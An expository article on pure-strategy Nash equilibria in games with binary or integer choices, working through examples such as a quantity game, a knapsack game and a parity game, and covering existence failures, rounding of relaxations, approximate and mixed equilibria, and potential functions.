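# Pure-strategy equilibria in games with binary or integer choices: existence, number, and conflict with each player's own optimum

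## Discrete games, best responses and pure equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' decisions as well as its own. Its most widely used solution is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of decisions in which no participant can do better by changing only its own decision. Antoine Augustin Cournot applied the idea in 1838 to firms choosing how much to produce, and John Nash generalized it in two papers in 1950 and 1951.

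Many real decisions are indivisible, such as whether a firm opens a warehouse or how many aircraft an airline buys. A game built from such decisions is discrete, meaning that each player picks from a set of separate options, often 0 or 1, or a whole number of units. Some discrete games have no equilibrium unless players may randomise, and others have several. The outcome that one player would like best may not be an equilibrium.

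### Definitions

A game has a finite number of players. Player *i* has a set Xᵢ of available strategies, and a strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. Player *i* also has a cost function cᵢ, which assigns a number to every profile, and wants to minimize that number. Many authors instead use payoffs, which players want to maximize. A payoff is a cost with its sign reversed, so results for one also apply to the other. Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues (2023) list the usual background assumptions in *Integer Programming Games*: players choose simultaneously, may have conflicting interests, and know every player's strategy set and payoff function.

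Write xᵢ for the choice of player *i* and x₋ᵢ for the choices of everybody else. A best response of player *i* to x₋ᵢ is a choice in Xᵢ with the lowest cost while the others keep to x₋ᵢ. There may be more than one. A pure equilibrium is a strategy profile x\* in which every player's choice is a best response to the rest, so that for every player *i*

cᵢ(x\*ᵢ, x\*₋ᵢ) ≤ cᵢ(xᵢ, x\*₋ᵢ) for every xᵢ in Xᵢ.

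In a pure equilibrium, no player randomises. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a strategy profile that "counters" itself. One profile counters another when each player's strategy in the first is the best available against the others' strategies in the second.

The inequality covers changes by one player at a time. Two players who could both gain by changing their choices together may still be in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone.

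A player's regret at a profile is the most it could gain by changing only its own choice. At a pure equilibrium, every player's regret is zero. If regrets are positive but small, the profile is an approximate equilibrium. *Computing Nash equilibria for integer programming games* (Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso, 2020) uses the term ε-equilibrium for a profile at which no player can gain more than ε.

An equilibrium is strict if each player's best response is unique, so that any player who deviates alone ends up worse off. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) includes a game with one strict equilibrium and one that is not strict. Two players have two options each, and both receive 1 if both take the first option and 0 otherwise. Both taking the first option is a strict equilibrium. Both taking the second is also an equilibrium, but it is not strict because a player who switches alone still gets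 0. Nash labelled it an example of instability.

An equilibrium strategy is a choice that a player makes in at least one pure equilibrium. Dragotto and Scatamacchia (2021), in *The ZERO Regrets Algorithm*, define the set of these strategies separately for each player, so one can ask whether a player's particular decision can occur in any pure equilibrium.

### The quantity game

A small example from Sagratella (2018), in *Computing all solutions of Nash equilibrium problems with discrete strategy sets*, puts these definitions to work. Player 1 picks an integer *x* from 0 to 9 and player 2 picks an integer *y* from 0 to 9. Their costs are

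c₁(x, y) = 4.5x² + 7xy − 72x

c₂(x, y) = 4.5y² + 7xy − 72y.

The two formulas are symmetric. Reversing the sign of player 1's cost gives a payoff of x(72 − 4.5x − 7y). This has the same form as a firm's revenue from selling *x* units at a price that falls as either firm sells more, hence the name "quantity game" here. The players affect each other only through the term 7xy, which makes each additional unit worth less to a player as the other player's number rises.

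For a fixed *y*, player 1's cost is a parabola in *x* with its lowest point at 8 − 7y/9. A parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, so player 1's best response is the integer nearest to that value. Two integers would tie only if 8 − 7y/9 were exactly halfway between them, which never happens when *y* is an integer. The same rule gives player 2's best response to *x*, so every best response in this game is unique.

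| Other player's number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest point with fractions | 8 | 7.22 | 6.44 | 5.67 | 4.89 | 4.11 | 3.33 | 2.56 | 1.78 | 1 |
| Best response | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

To find the equilibria, we use the table to look up player 1's best response to each number player 2 could choose, then player 2's best response to that. If the second lookup returns player 2's original number, the pair is an equilibrium. For example, if player 2 chooses 3, player 1's best response is 6, and player 2's best response to 6 is 3, so (6, 3) is an equilibrium. If player 2 chooses 0, player 1's best response is 8, but player 2's best response to 8 is 2, so no equilibrium has player 2 choosing 0. Checking all ten numbers gives four pure equilibria: (3, 6), (4, 5), (5, 4) and (6, 3). All four are strict because every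 best response is unique.

| Equilibrium (x, y) | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | −49.5 | −144 |
| (4, 5) | −76 | −107.5 |
| (5, 4) | −107.5 | −76 |
| (6, 3) | −144 | −49.5 |

In each equilibrium, the player with the larger number does better. Player 1 does worst of all four at (3, 6), but it cannot improve on its own. Against a 6, its cost is −49.5 if it chooses 3, and would rise to −42 if it chose 2 or −48 if it chose 4. It would much prefer (6, 3), but player 2 would have to change its choice too.

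Some profiles are only approximate equilibria. At (5, 5) each player has a cost of −72.5 and could lower it to −76 by switching to 4, so each has a regret of 3.5 and the profile is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 3.5. If both switch at the same time, the profile becomes (4, 4), where each would do better by returning to 5.

Each player's equilibrium strategies are 3, 4, 5 and 6. The numbers 1, 2, 7 and 8 are best responses to some strategy of the other player but appear in no equilibrium, and 0 and 9 are never best responses. A pair of equilibrium strategies is not always an equilibrium. Each player chooses 3 in some equilibrium, but (3, 3) is not one, since the best response to 3 is 6. Nash reserved the term "equilibrium strategies" for games he called solvable, in which every combination of the players' equilibrium strategies is an equilibrium. The quantity game is not solvable, so the term is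 used here in the broader sense that Dragotto and Scatamacchia give it.

### Integer programming games

When each player has one variable with ten options, a table is enough to find best responses. A company planning production at thirty sites has too many options to list, so finding even one best response requires solving an optimisation problem.

An integer program is the problem of minimising or maximising a function of several whole-number variables subject to linear inequalities. In an integer programming game, each player solves an integer program whose objective also depends on the other players' variables. Köppe, Ryan and Queyranne (2008) introduced the class in *Rational Generating Functions and Integer Programming Games*, defining a player's strategy set as the integer points in a polytope, a bounded region described by linear inequalities. One of their examples extends Cournot's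 model to manufacturers of indivisible goods. Each manufacturer chooses a whole number of units of every product within its resource limits and pays a fixed cost for each product it makes. Later authors have widened the definition, some by letting players control continuous variables as well as integer ones.

Köppe and colleagues also proved that every finite game can be written as an integer programming game. Each player has one 0/1 variable for each option, and the variables must add up to 1, so exactly one equals 1 and marks the player's choice. A suitable formula in these variables then gives the payoffs. The advantage of integer programming games is that they can describe large games briefly. A player choosing any subset of 50 projects has 2⁵⁰ options, about a million billion, but 50 binary variables and perhaps a budget constraint describe them all.

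In these games, the other players' choices affect how good an option is for a player, but not whether it is available. Hao, Lee and colleagues (2026) study games without this restriction in *Computing Equilibria in Integer Programming Games with Shared Constraints*. In one of their examples, player 1 picks a number up to 5, player 2 picks a number from 1 to 4, and the two numbers may not sum to more than 6. Player 1 can then choose 4 only if player 2 has chosen 1 or 2, so a deviation that would break an equilibrium in one situation can be unavailable in another. Neither the quantity game nor the next example has such a shared limit.

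### The knapsack game

In a knapsack problem, a player with limited capacity decides which items to take. Dragotto and Scatamacchia give a two-player version with two items. Item 1 weighs 3, item 2 weighs 2, and each player can carry at most 4. Neither player can carry both items, so each has three feasible choices: nothing, item 1, or item 2. Both players may take the same item, but doing so changes what it is worth to them.

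For i = 1, 2, let xᵢ equal 1 if player 1 takes item i and 0 otherwise, and define yᵢ in the same way for player 2. Player 1 maximises 6x₁ + x₂ − 4x₁y₁ + 6x₂y₂, and player 2 maximises 4y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁y₁ − x₂y₂. Sharing item 1 lowers player 1's payoff by 4, and sharing item 2 raises it by 6. Sharing either item lowers player 2's payoff by 1. The table gives player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Player 2: nothing | Player 2: item 1 | Player 2: item 2 |
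|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1: item 1** | 6, 0 | 2, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Player 1: item 2** | 1, 0 | 1, 4 | 7, 1 |

Item 1 gives player 2 a payoff of 3 or 4, depending on what player 1 chooses, and no other choice gives it more than 2. Item 1 therefore strictly dominates the alternatives, meaning that it is better than each of them whatever player 1 does. A strictly dominated choice is never a best response, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium.

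Player 1 has no dominant choice, since item 2 is its best response if player 2 takes item 2. But player 1 knows player 2's payoffs and can work out that a rational player 2 will take item 1. Against item 1, player 1 gets 0 from taking nothing, 2 from item 1 and 1 from item 2. The only pure equilibrium is therefore for both to take item 1, with payoffs of 2 and 3, and it is strict. Player 1's highest payoff in the table, 7, is in a different cell.

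### Mixed equilibria and the interest of pure ones

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's choices. A mixed equilibrium is a profile of such strategies in which no player can improve its expected cost or payoff by changing only its own probabilities. Pure equilibria are the special case in which each player puts probability 1 on a single choice. To test a mixed profile, it is enough to check deviations to pure choices, because the expected payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from the choices in it and cannot exceed the best of them. For the same reason, every choice that a player uses with positive probability in equilibrium must be a best response.

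Another example from Nash's 1951 paper has both pure and mixed equilibria. Two players have two options each, and both receive 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they do not. Matching on either option is a pure equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin, which gives both an expected payoff of −4.5. Neither can do better, because both options have the same expected payoff against an opponent who is tossing a coin.

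By Nash's theorem, every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players and finitely many choices for each, has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso similarly report that integer programming games in which some variables may be continuous have a mixed equilibrium whenever every player's strategy set is nonempty and bounded.

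Despite that guarantee, there are several reasons to concentrate on pure equilibria. Osborne and Rubinstein's lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2001) describe a mixed equilibrium as a model of a steady state in which probabilistic rules govern people's choices, or in which players are uncertain what their opponents will do. That suits poker better than a decision about where to build a factory, which a firm makes once and is unlikely to make at random. A regulator who wants to recommend a plan to several companies also needs definite choices to recommend. Another reason comes from the theory of learning. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) studies a standard family of rules by which players adjust their behaviour over repeated play, and proves that only strict equilibria can be both stable and attracting under them.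 A player who mixes between two choices is indifferent between them, so a strict equilibrium is always pure. Some mixed equilibria are stable in a weaker sense, as *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) shows, though play does not converge to them. Finally, a pure equilibrium of a game in integers is a list of integers, whereas mixed equilibria can involve irrational probabilities even in simple games. In the only equilibrium of a three-player poker game that Nash analysed, the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308.

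Pure strategies are conceptually simpler than mixed strategies, but *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) notes that the computational problems they raise appear to be harder. The first difficulty is that a pure equilibrium may not exist.

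## Why a pure equilibrium may not exist

When choices are divisible, a classical theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium under fairly mild conditions. Whole-number choices violate one of these conditions, so even a game with two players and two options each may have no pure equilibrium.

### The existence argument for continuous games

The theorem is named after Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan. Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso (2017), in *Existence of Nash equilibria on integer programming games*, note that it covers the classical versions of Cournot's model. It requires each player's strategy set to be nonempty, compact and convex. A set of numbers or vectors is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, and convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Each player's cost function must be continuous and must also be convex in that player's own choice,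 meaning that its graph is bowl-shaped or straight when the others' choices are fixed.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum, so each player has at least one best response to whatever the others do.
2. If two choices are both best responses, every choice on the segment between them is available, because the strategy set is convex, and costs no more, because the cost is convex. The set of best responses is therefore convex.
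3. If a sequence of profiles converges, and a sequence of best responses to them also converges, continuity makes the second limit a best response to the first.
4. Take the rule that assigns to each profile all the combinations of best responses to it. Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 that a rule with these three properties, on a nonempty compact convex set, has a fixed point. Here a fixed point is a profile in which every player's choice is a best response to the rest, which is a pure equilibrium.

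Nash used the same argument in 1950 for mixed strategies. It works there because the set of probability distributions over a list of options is convex even though the list is not.

Most of the argument still holds when choices are whole numbers. The set {0, 1, …, 9} is compact, the cost formulas are unchanged, and a best response always exists. But the set is not convex, because it contains 4 and 5 but nothing between them, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply. An equilibrium may still exist, and the quantity game has four.

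### The parity game

Sagratella gives an example in which the promise fails. Player 1 picks an integer *x* from 0 to 9, player 2 picks an integer *y* from 0 to 9, and their costs are

c₁(x, y) = ½x² + xy − 9x

c₂(x, y) = ½y² − xy.

For a fixed *y*, player 1's cost is a parabola with its lowest point at x = 9 − y. For a fixed *x*, player 2's cost is lowest at y = x. Both values are integers between 0 and 9, so they are the players' unique best responses. An equilibrium would need both x + y = 9 and x = y, which gives 2x = 9. No integer solves this equation because 9 is odd, which is why the game is called a "parity game".

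If fractions are allowed, (4.5, 4.5) is an equilibrium. With integers only, the players' moves can cycle around that point. From (4, 4), player 1 prefers to move to 5. Player 2 then follows to 5, player 1 goes back to 4, and player 2 follows, returning them to (4, 4).

One might suspect that the cost functions are badly behaved, but they satisfy an even stronger condition than the theorem asks for. Write F for the list of the players' marginal costs, each with respect to the player's own choice. Here F = (x + y − 9, y − x). F is strongly monotone if there is a positive number m such that, for any two profiles a and b,

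(F(a) − F(b)) · (a − b) ≥ m‖a − b‖².

If two profiles of the parity game differ by (u, v), the left side is u(u + v) + v(v − u) = u² + v², so the condition holds with m = 1. The quantity game also satisfies the condition, with m = 2. In a continuous game with compact convex strategy sets, strong monotonicity guarantees exactly one equilibrium. But restricting the players to integers leaves no equilibrium in the parity game and four in the quantity game. Sagratella concludes that compactness and strong monotonicity, even together, cannot guarantee an equilibrium in a discrete game.

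### The smallest example

If only one player has a real choice, that player's best option is an equilibrium, so the smallest possible counterexample has two players with two options each. Let x₁ and x₂ be 0 or 1, with costs

c₁ = x₁(2x₂ − 1)

c₂ = −x₂(2x₁ − 1).

When x₂ is 1, player 1's cost is x₁, so it prefers 0. When x₂ is 0, its cost is −x₁, so it prefers 1. Player 1 therefore wants to differ from player 2. The sign is reversed for player 2, so player 2 wants to match player 1. The table gives player 1's cost first.

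| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **x₁ = 1** | −1, 0 | 1, −1 |

Player 1 can lower its cost by 1 by switching in the two cells where the numbers match, and player 2 can do the same in the other two. Carvalho and colleagues use the same game with the players' roles exchanged and all numbers multiplied by 9. The parity game also contains a version of it. If both players may choose only 4 or 5, player 1 wants to differ and player 2 wants to match, with 0.5 at stake instead of 1.

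The same conflict can arise in a game that wasn't designed to produce it. Rosenthal (1973), in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, describes a road network in which player 1 sends one vehicle from A to B and a dispatcher sends two from A to C. Each vehicle can take the direct road or go through the other town. When *n* vehicles use the road from A to B, it costs each of them 2*n* + 3. The road from A to C costs each vehicle 0, 6 or 7 when it carries one, two or three. The road from B to C costs each vehicle 4*n* when *n* vehicles use it, and the road from C to B is free.

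Suppose the dispatcher sends both vehicles directly to C. Player 1's best response is the direct road to B, at a cost of 5 instead of 7. The dispatcher can then cut its total cost from 12 to 11 by sending one vehicle through B. That makes the road to B busier, so player 1 switches to the route through C, at a cost of 6 instead of 7. The dispatcher then sends both vehicles directly to C again, which lowers its total cost from 15 to 14, and the cycle repeats. Sending both vehicles through B is worse for the dispatcher whichever route player 1 takes, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If each vehicle had its own driver, Rosenthal's theorem would guarantee a pure equilibrium.

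Industrial models can also lack a pure equilibrium. *Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classical existence theorems do not apply to power markets because the producers' models contain integer variables, and cites proofs that many power and gas market instances have no equilibrium.

### Relaxing and rounding

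A common way to handle integer variables is to ignore the integer requirement, solve the easier continuous problem, and round the answer. For a game, this means first finding an equilibrium of the continuous relaxation, which is the same game with fractional choices allowed.

Sagratella states as a proposition that an integer equilibrium of the relaxation is also an equilibrium of the discrete game, so it needs no rounding. At such an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to any other number, whole or fractional, so none can gain by switching to a whole one. For example, changing the 9 in player 1's cost in the parity game to an 8 puts the relaxation's equilibrium at (4, 4), which is then also an equilibrium of the integer game, so whether this game has a pure equilibrium depends on whether that coefficient is odd or even.

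The converse of the proposition is false, because an equilibrium of the discrete game need not be one of the relaxation. In the quantity game, the relaxation's only equilibrium is (4.5, 4.5), so none of the four integer equilibria is an equilibrium of the relaxation. The parity game's relaxation has the same equilibrium point, so the effects of rounding in the two games are easy to compare.

| Rounding of (4.5, 4.5) | Regrets in the parity game | Regrets in the quantity game |
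|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0.5, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| (4, 5) | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| (5, 4) | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| (5, 5) | 0.5, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 |

In the parity game, none of the four roundings is an equilibrium, because the game has no pure equilibrium. In the quantity game, two of the four are equilibria, but rounding cannot reach the equilibria (3, 6) and (6, 3), because both numbers are 1.5 away from the relaxed solution.

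Some equilibria of the discrete game are even further from the relaxation's equilibrium. In another of Sagratella's games, the players choose integers from −1 to 2 and have costs (7/16)x² − xy + ½x and ½y² − ¾xy. This game is also strongly monotone, and its relaxation has a single equilibrium at (−1, −0.75). Rounding to the nearest integers gives (−1, −1), which is an equilibrium of the discrete game, but so are (1, 1) and (2, 2), the latter at the opposite corner of the grid.

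A rounded solution can also misrepresent the whole system. Rosenthal considers six travellers going from the same starting point to different destinations. Each has a private direct route, which costs 40 times the square of the flow on it, and a route through a shared road, which costs 7 plus the total flow on that road. His continuous model splits each traveller's flow so that both routes cost the same. Each traveller then sends half their flow along each route, at a cost of 10, and the shared road carries a total flow of 3.

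If each traveller must choose a single route, the direct route has a cost of 40 and the shared road a cost of at most 13, so all six take the shared road in the only equilibrium. Traffic on that road is then 6, twice what the continuous model predicts. The continuous model puts half of each traveller on the shared road. Rounding each half to 0 or 1 gives 64 possible profiles, and only one of them is the equilibrium. Sending three travellers each way would match the predicted traffic, but any one of the three on direct routes could then cut their cost from 40 to 11 by switching.

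### Settling for small regret

If no profile is exactly stable, one can look for the profile that comes closest. A natural measure is the largest regret of any player, and in the parity game it has a simple formula. Each player's cost rises by half the squared distance from its best response, so the regrets at (x, y) are

½(x + y − 9)² for player 1 and ½(y − x)² for player 2.

The two expressions in brackets differ by 2x − 9, which is odd, so one of them must be odd. An odd integer is at least 1 in absolute value, so one player's regret is at least 0.5. Only the four roundings of (4.5, 4.5) reach this bound, because reaching it requires one bracket to be 0 and the other to be 1 or −1. The parity game therefore has an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.5 and for no smaller ε.

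Whether 0.5 is a lot depends on the size of the costs, so Duguet and colleagues allow both an additive tolerance β and a multiplicative tolerance α. When a player's best-response cost is positive, the player's actual cost may be at most α times the best-response cost, plus β. When the best-response cost is negative, as it is around the relaxed equilibrium of the parity game, it is divided by α instead. With β = 0 and the same α for both players, the smallest α that works in the parity game is 25/24, at (4, 4) and (5, 4), where the dissatisfied player has a cost of −12 and could have −12.5. At (4, 5) and (5, 5), the figures are −7.5 and −8, so α must be at least 16/15. All four profiles need the same additive tolerance of 0.5 when α = 1, but (4, 4) and (5, 4) need a smaller multiplicative tolerance when β = 0.

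Neither measure helps much in the binary matching game. Every profile has a largest regret of exactly 1, so none is more stable than another, and multiplying the costs by 1,000 raises that regret to 1,000. A method that searches for approximate equilibria may therefore find none within a given tolerance. When the algorithm of Duguet and colleagues stops, it has either found an approximate equilibrium within the chosen α and β or proved that none exists.

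The prospects for a pure equilibrium are better in large games where each player reacts only to the total or average of everybody's choices. *Approximate Nash equilibria in large nonconvex aggregative games* (2020) uses the main tool, the Shapley–Folkman lemma, which concerns sums of many sets with gaps in them, such as {0, 1}. If a total can be reached once the gaps are filled, the lemma shows that it can be reached with only a few of the sets contributing a value from a gap. When the total is a single number, at most one set needs to. For example, nine players choosing between 0 and 1 can reach a total of 4.5 if four choose 1, four choose 0 and one is allowed to choose ½. Rounding that last choice to 0 or 1 moves the total by only half a unit, which matters less as the number of players grows.

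This works only if a fractional choice costs the weighted average of what the whole-number choices cost. Rosenthal's continuous model lacks this property. Half a unit of flow on a direct route costs 10 per unit, or 5 in total, while the average cost of sending nothing and sending a whole unit is 20. Rounding therefore fails badly there, even though each traveller is affected only by the total flow on the shared road.

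### Randomising, and where it stops helping

The other fallback is to let players randomise, since Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in every finite game. In the parity game, each player chooses 4 or 5 with probability one half. Player 2's number then averages 4.5, so player 1's expected cost from choosing x is ½x² − 4.5x. This equals −10 at both 4 and 5 and is higher at every other integer. Player 2's expected cost has the same form, so neither player can do better by changing strategy.

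This is the game's only equilibrium. Only the average of the opponent's number affects a player's decision, and a player is willing to mix only if the lowest point of its parabola lies halfway between two integers. If one player did not mix, the opponent would have a single best integer and would not mix either, which is impossible because the game has no pure equilibrium. So both players mix, and both averages must end in .5. Each player's average must equal the lowest point of its own parabola, since that is the only number ending in .5 between the two integers it mixes. The averages therefore satisfy the relaxation's equations, so both are 4.5.

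The mixed equilibrium differs from the fractional one at (4.5, 4.5), although the two look similar. Rosenthal makes this point about traffic, where choosing between two routes at random does not correspond to splitting a flow between them. In the parity game, each player's expected cost is −10 when randomising and −10.125 when choosing 4.5 exactly, because the cost is convex in the player's own number and varying that number raises the expected cost. In the binary matching game, costs are linear in each player's own choice, so tossing a fair coin and choosing ½ lead to the same expected costs.

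Randomising does not make the final choices stable either. The mixed equilibrium of the parity game produces each of (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 5) with probability one quarter. Whichever occurs, one player could gain 0.5 by changing its number after seeing the other's. The equilibrium is stable only if the players cannot revise their choices after the draw.

If strategy sets are unbounded, even a mixed equilibrium may not exist. In a construction from Carvalho and colleagues' 2020 paper, one player chooses a number w₀ with no upper limit and receives (1 − z₀)w₀, where z₀ is the other player's 0/1 choice. If the other player always has a reason to set z₀ = 0, the first player can always do better by choosing a larger w₀. The first player therefore has no best response, and the game has no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

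In a mixed equilibrium, the probabilities may all have to be irrational, as in Nash's poker game, but this cannot happen in two-player games with rational payoffs.

Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2026), in *When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?*, found that a game's only equilibria can involve irrational numbers even when players do not randomise. In these "mixed-integer" games, players control both integer and continuous variables, such as whether to run a plant and how much to produce. All the numbers that define the game are rational, and costs may include squares of a player's own variables and products of different players' variables. The paper proves that if such a game has an equilibrium, it is guaranteed to have a rational one only when each player's cost is linear in its own variables and its constraints do not depend on the others' choices. If either condition fails,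 some games have only irrational equilibria.

One of the paper's examples has three players. Players 1 and 2 each decide whether to be active and, if so, choose a level between −5 and 5. Player 3 controls a number y₃ between −5 and 4 and a separate on/off switch. The costs are such that in any equilibrium the switch is off, player 1 is active and player 2 is not. With the switch off, however, players 1 and 2 face exactly the same problem. Being inactive costs 0, and being active at the best level costs

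−¼y₃² + y₃ + 1.

Two players with the same problem can make opposite choices in equilibrium only if both are indifferent, so this expression must equal 0. The only solution in player 3's range is y₃ = 2 − 2√2, or about −0.828. Player 3's cost does not depend on y₃, so player 3 cannot lower it by choosing another value, and the profile is an equilibrium.

A computer working with fractions can only approximate this number. If player 3 chooses −0.83 instead, player 2 can gain about 0.002 by becoming active, so the result is only an approximate equilibrium. Duguet and colleagues conclude that, in general, no algorithm can compute exact equilibria for these classes of games in finite time.

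## Conditions that guarantee a pure equilibrium

Several classes of discrete games always have a pure equilibrium, and most of the proofs use one of two ideas. In some games, every move that benefits the player making it lowers one common function, which cannot fall forever. In others, the choices can be ordered so that best responses preserve the order. Neither idea needs convex strategy sets, so both apply to integer choices. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For instance, the knapsack game has a pure equilibrium because player 2 has a dominant choice.

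### Potential functions

A function P of the strategy profile is a potential if, whenever one player changes its choice and the others keep theirs, P changes by exactly as much as that player's cost:

cᵢ(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − cᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = P(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − P(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

Rosenthal used such a function for traffic in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined the general class of potential games in 1996.

Every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium, because any profile that minimises the potential P is one. Such a profile exists because P takes finitely many values. If it were not an equilibrium, some player could lower its cost by changing only its own choice. P would then fall by the same amount, which is impossible because P is already at its minimum.

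The same equation implies that if players move one at a time, and each move lowers the mover's cost, they must eventually reach an equilibrium. Each move lowers P, so no profile can occur twice. Since there are finitely many profiles, the moves must stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium. Simultaneous moves may never reach one, as in the quantity game, where play switched between (5, 5) and (4, 4).

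The quantity game has the potential

P(x, y) = 4.5x² + 7xy + 4.5y² − 72x − 72y.

The terms that contain *x* sum to player 1's cost, and the rest do not change when player 1 moves. The same holds for player 2 and *y*. The table shows P in the middle of the grid.

| | y = 3 | y = 4 | y = 5 | y = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 3** | −288 | −307.5 | −318 | **−319.5** |
| **x = 4** | −307.5 | −320 | **−323.5** | −318 |
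| **x = 5** | −318 | **−323.5** | −320 | −307.5 |
| **x = 6** | **−319.5** | −318 | −307.5 | −288 |

An equilibrium is a cell with the lowest value in both its row and its column. The four equilibria are in bold. The potential is lowest at (4, 5) and (5, 4), where it is −323.5. Sagratella uses the game to show that the other two equilibria, (3, 6) and (6, 3), do not minimise the potential, which is −319.5 at both.

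Rewriting the formula shows why players can get stuck there:

P(x, y) = 4(x + y − 9)² + ½(x − y)² − 324.

The potential has a narrow valley along the line x + y = 9, and the valley floor slopes down towards the middle. Both players must move to stay in the valley, because one number must rise as the other falls. A player who moves one unit alone leaves the valley, which adds 4 to P. If the move narrows the gap between the numbers from *g* to *g* − 1, the second term falls by *g* − ½. P therefore changes by 4.5 − *g*, so the move benefits the player only if the gap is at least 5. It does at (2, 7), but not at (3, 6), where the gap is 3.

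The potential does not measure how well the players do as a group. Their total cost is −193.5 at (3, 6) and −183.5 at (4, 5), so the equilibria that minimise the potential have a higher total cost.

### Why the continuous case is simpler

In a continuous game with a smooth convex potential P, every equilibrium minimises P. At an equilibrium, no player can lower P by a small change to its own choice. Because P is smooth, its slope in any direction is a combination of its slopes in the individual players' directions, so no direction leads down. A convex function is at its global minimum at any point where no direction leads down. In the relaxed quantity game, the point (4.5, 4.5), where P is −324, is both the only equilibrium and the only minimiser. With integer choices, moving from (3, 6) to (4, 5) lowers P, even though neither player's change would lower it alone.

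The potential must be convex in all the choices together. Suppose two players choose numbers between −1 and 1 and both have the cost x² + y² − 3xy. Each player's cost is convex in its own choice, and (0, 0) is an equilibrium. Both players have a cost of 0 there, but they would each have a cost of −1 at (1, 1).

Ui (2006), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, shows that two players with a 0/1 choice each are enough for the match to break down. Both receive the payoff

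v = −x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂ + x₁/3 + x₂/2,

so v is also a potential, which players now want to maximise. With fractions allowed, v is strictly concave and the only equilibrium is (7/18, 4/9). With binary choices, v is 0 at (0, 0), −1/6 at (1, 1), −2/3 at (1, 0) and −1/2 at (0, 1). Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria, but only the first maximises v.

If a potential that players minimise has Ui's "larger midpoint property", every equilibrium minimises it. The property applies to any two profiles that are two unit steps apart. If their potentials differ, some profile halfway between them must have a lower potential than the higher of the two. If their potentials are equal, some halfway profile must have a potential no higher than theirs. The proof follows a path from an equilibrium towards any other profile, one unit at a time, always moving to the available profile with the lowest potential. The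 first step cannot lower the potential, because the path starts at an equilibrium, and the property then rules out a decrease at any later step. The quantity game lacks the property because (4, 5) and (5, 4) both have a potential of −323.5, while the profiles between them, (4, 4) and (5, 5), have a higher potential of −320.

### Which games have a potential

A simple test can rule out a potential. If a game has a potential P, the movers' cost changes must add up to zero over any sequence of moves that returns to the starting profile, because P returns to its starting value. In the parity game, each of the four steps in the cycle around (4.5, 4.5) lowers the mover's cost by 0.5. The total is −2, so the game has no potential. For smooth cost formulas, the test amounts to comparing the players' interaction terms, which are 7xy for both players in the quantity game but xy and −xy in the parity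 game.

The existence proof needs only an ordinal potential, a function whose changes always have the same sign as the changes in the mover's cost or payoff, even if the amounts differ. The knapsack game has one, although it fails the loop test for an exact potential. Player 2's choices can be ranked 0 for nothing, 1 for item 2 and 2 for item 1, and Q defined as ten times this rank plus player 1's payoff. When player 1 moves, Q changes by exactly player 1's gain or loss. When player 2 moves to a better choice, the rank term adds at least 10 and player 1's payoff falls by at most 6, so Q still rises. Q is highest, at 22, when both players take item 1, which is the game's equilibrium.

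A still weaker version requires only that minimising the function over a player's own choice gives that player's best responses. Iimura, von Mouche and Watanabe (2017) find such a function for a class of location games. When positions in these games are integers, every sequence of improving best responses ends at an equilibrium, but a sequence in which players accept any improvement can go on forever.

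### Binary choices with pairwise interaction

Suppose each player chooses xᵢ = 0 or 1 and has the cost

cᵢ = bᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, summed over all other players j.

Here bᵢ is the player's own cost of choosing 1, and aᵢⱼ is what it adds to that cost if player *j* also chooses 1. If the interaction is symmetric, meaning that aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ for every pair, the game has a potential, which counts each pair once:

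P = Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, with the second sum over pairs i < j.

When player *i* switches from 0 to 1, both cᵢ and P change by bᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ. In *Quantal Response Equilibria in Binary Choice Games on Graphs*, Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov (2019) give the equivalent result for players on a network who choose −1 or +1. They note that a pure equilibrium may not exist when the interaction is asymmetric.

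The binary matching game is the simplest failure, with a₁₂ = 2 and a₂₁ = −2. Opposite signs are not necessary, however. Put three players in a ring and let each want to differ from the player before it:

c₁ = x₁(2x₃ − 1), c₂ = x₂(2x₁ − 1), c₃ = x₃(2x₂ − 1).

In an equilibrium, choices would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three players. Every nonzero interaction is positive, but each runs in only one direction.

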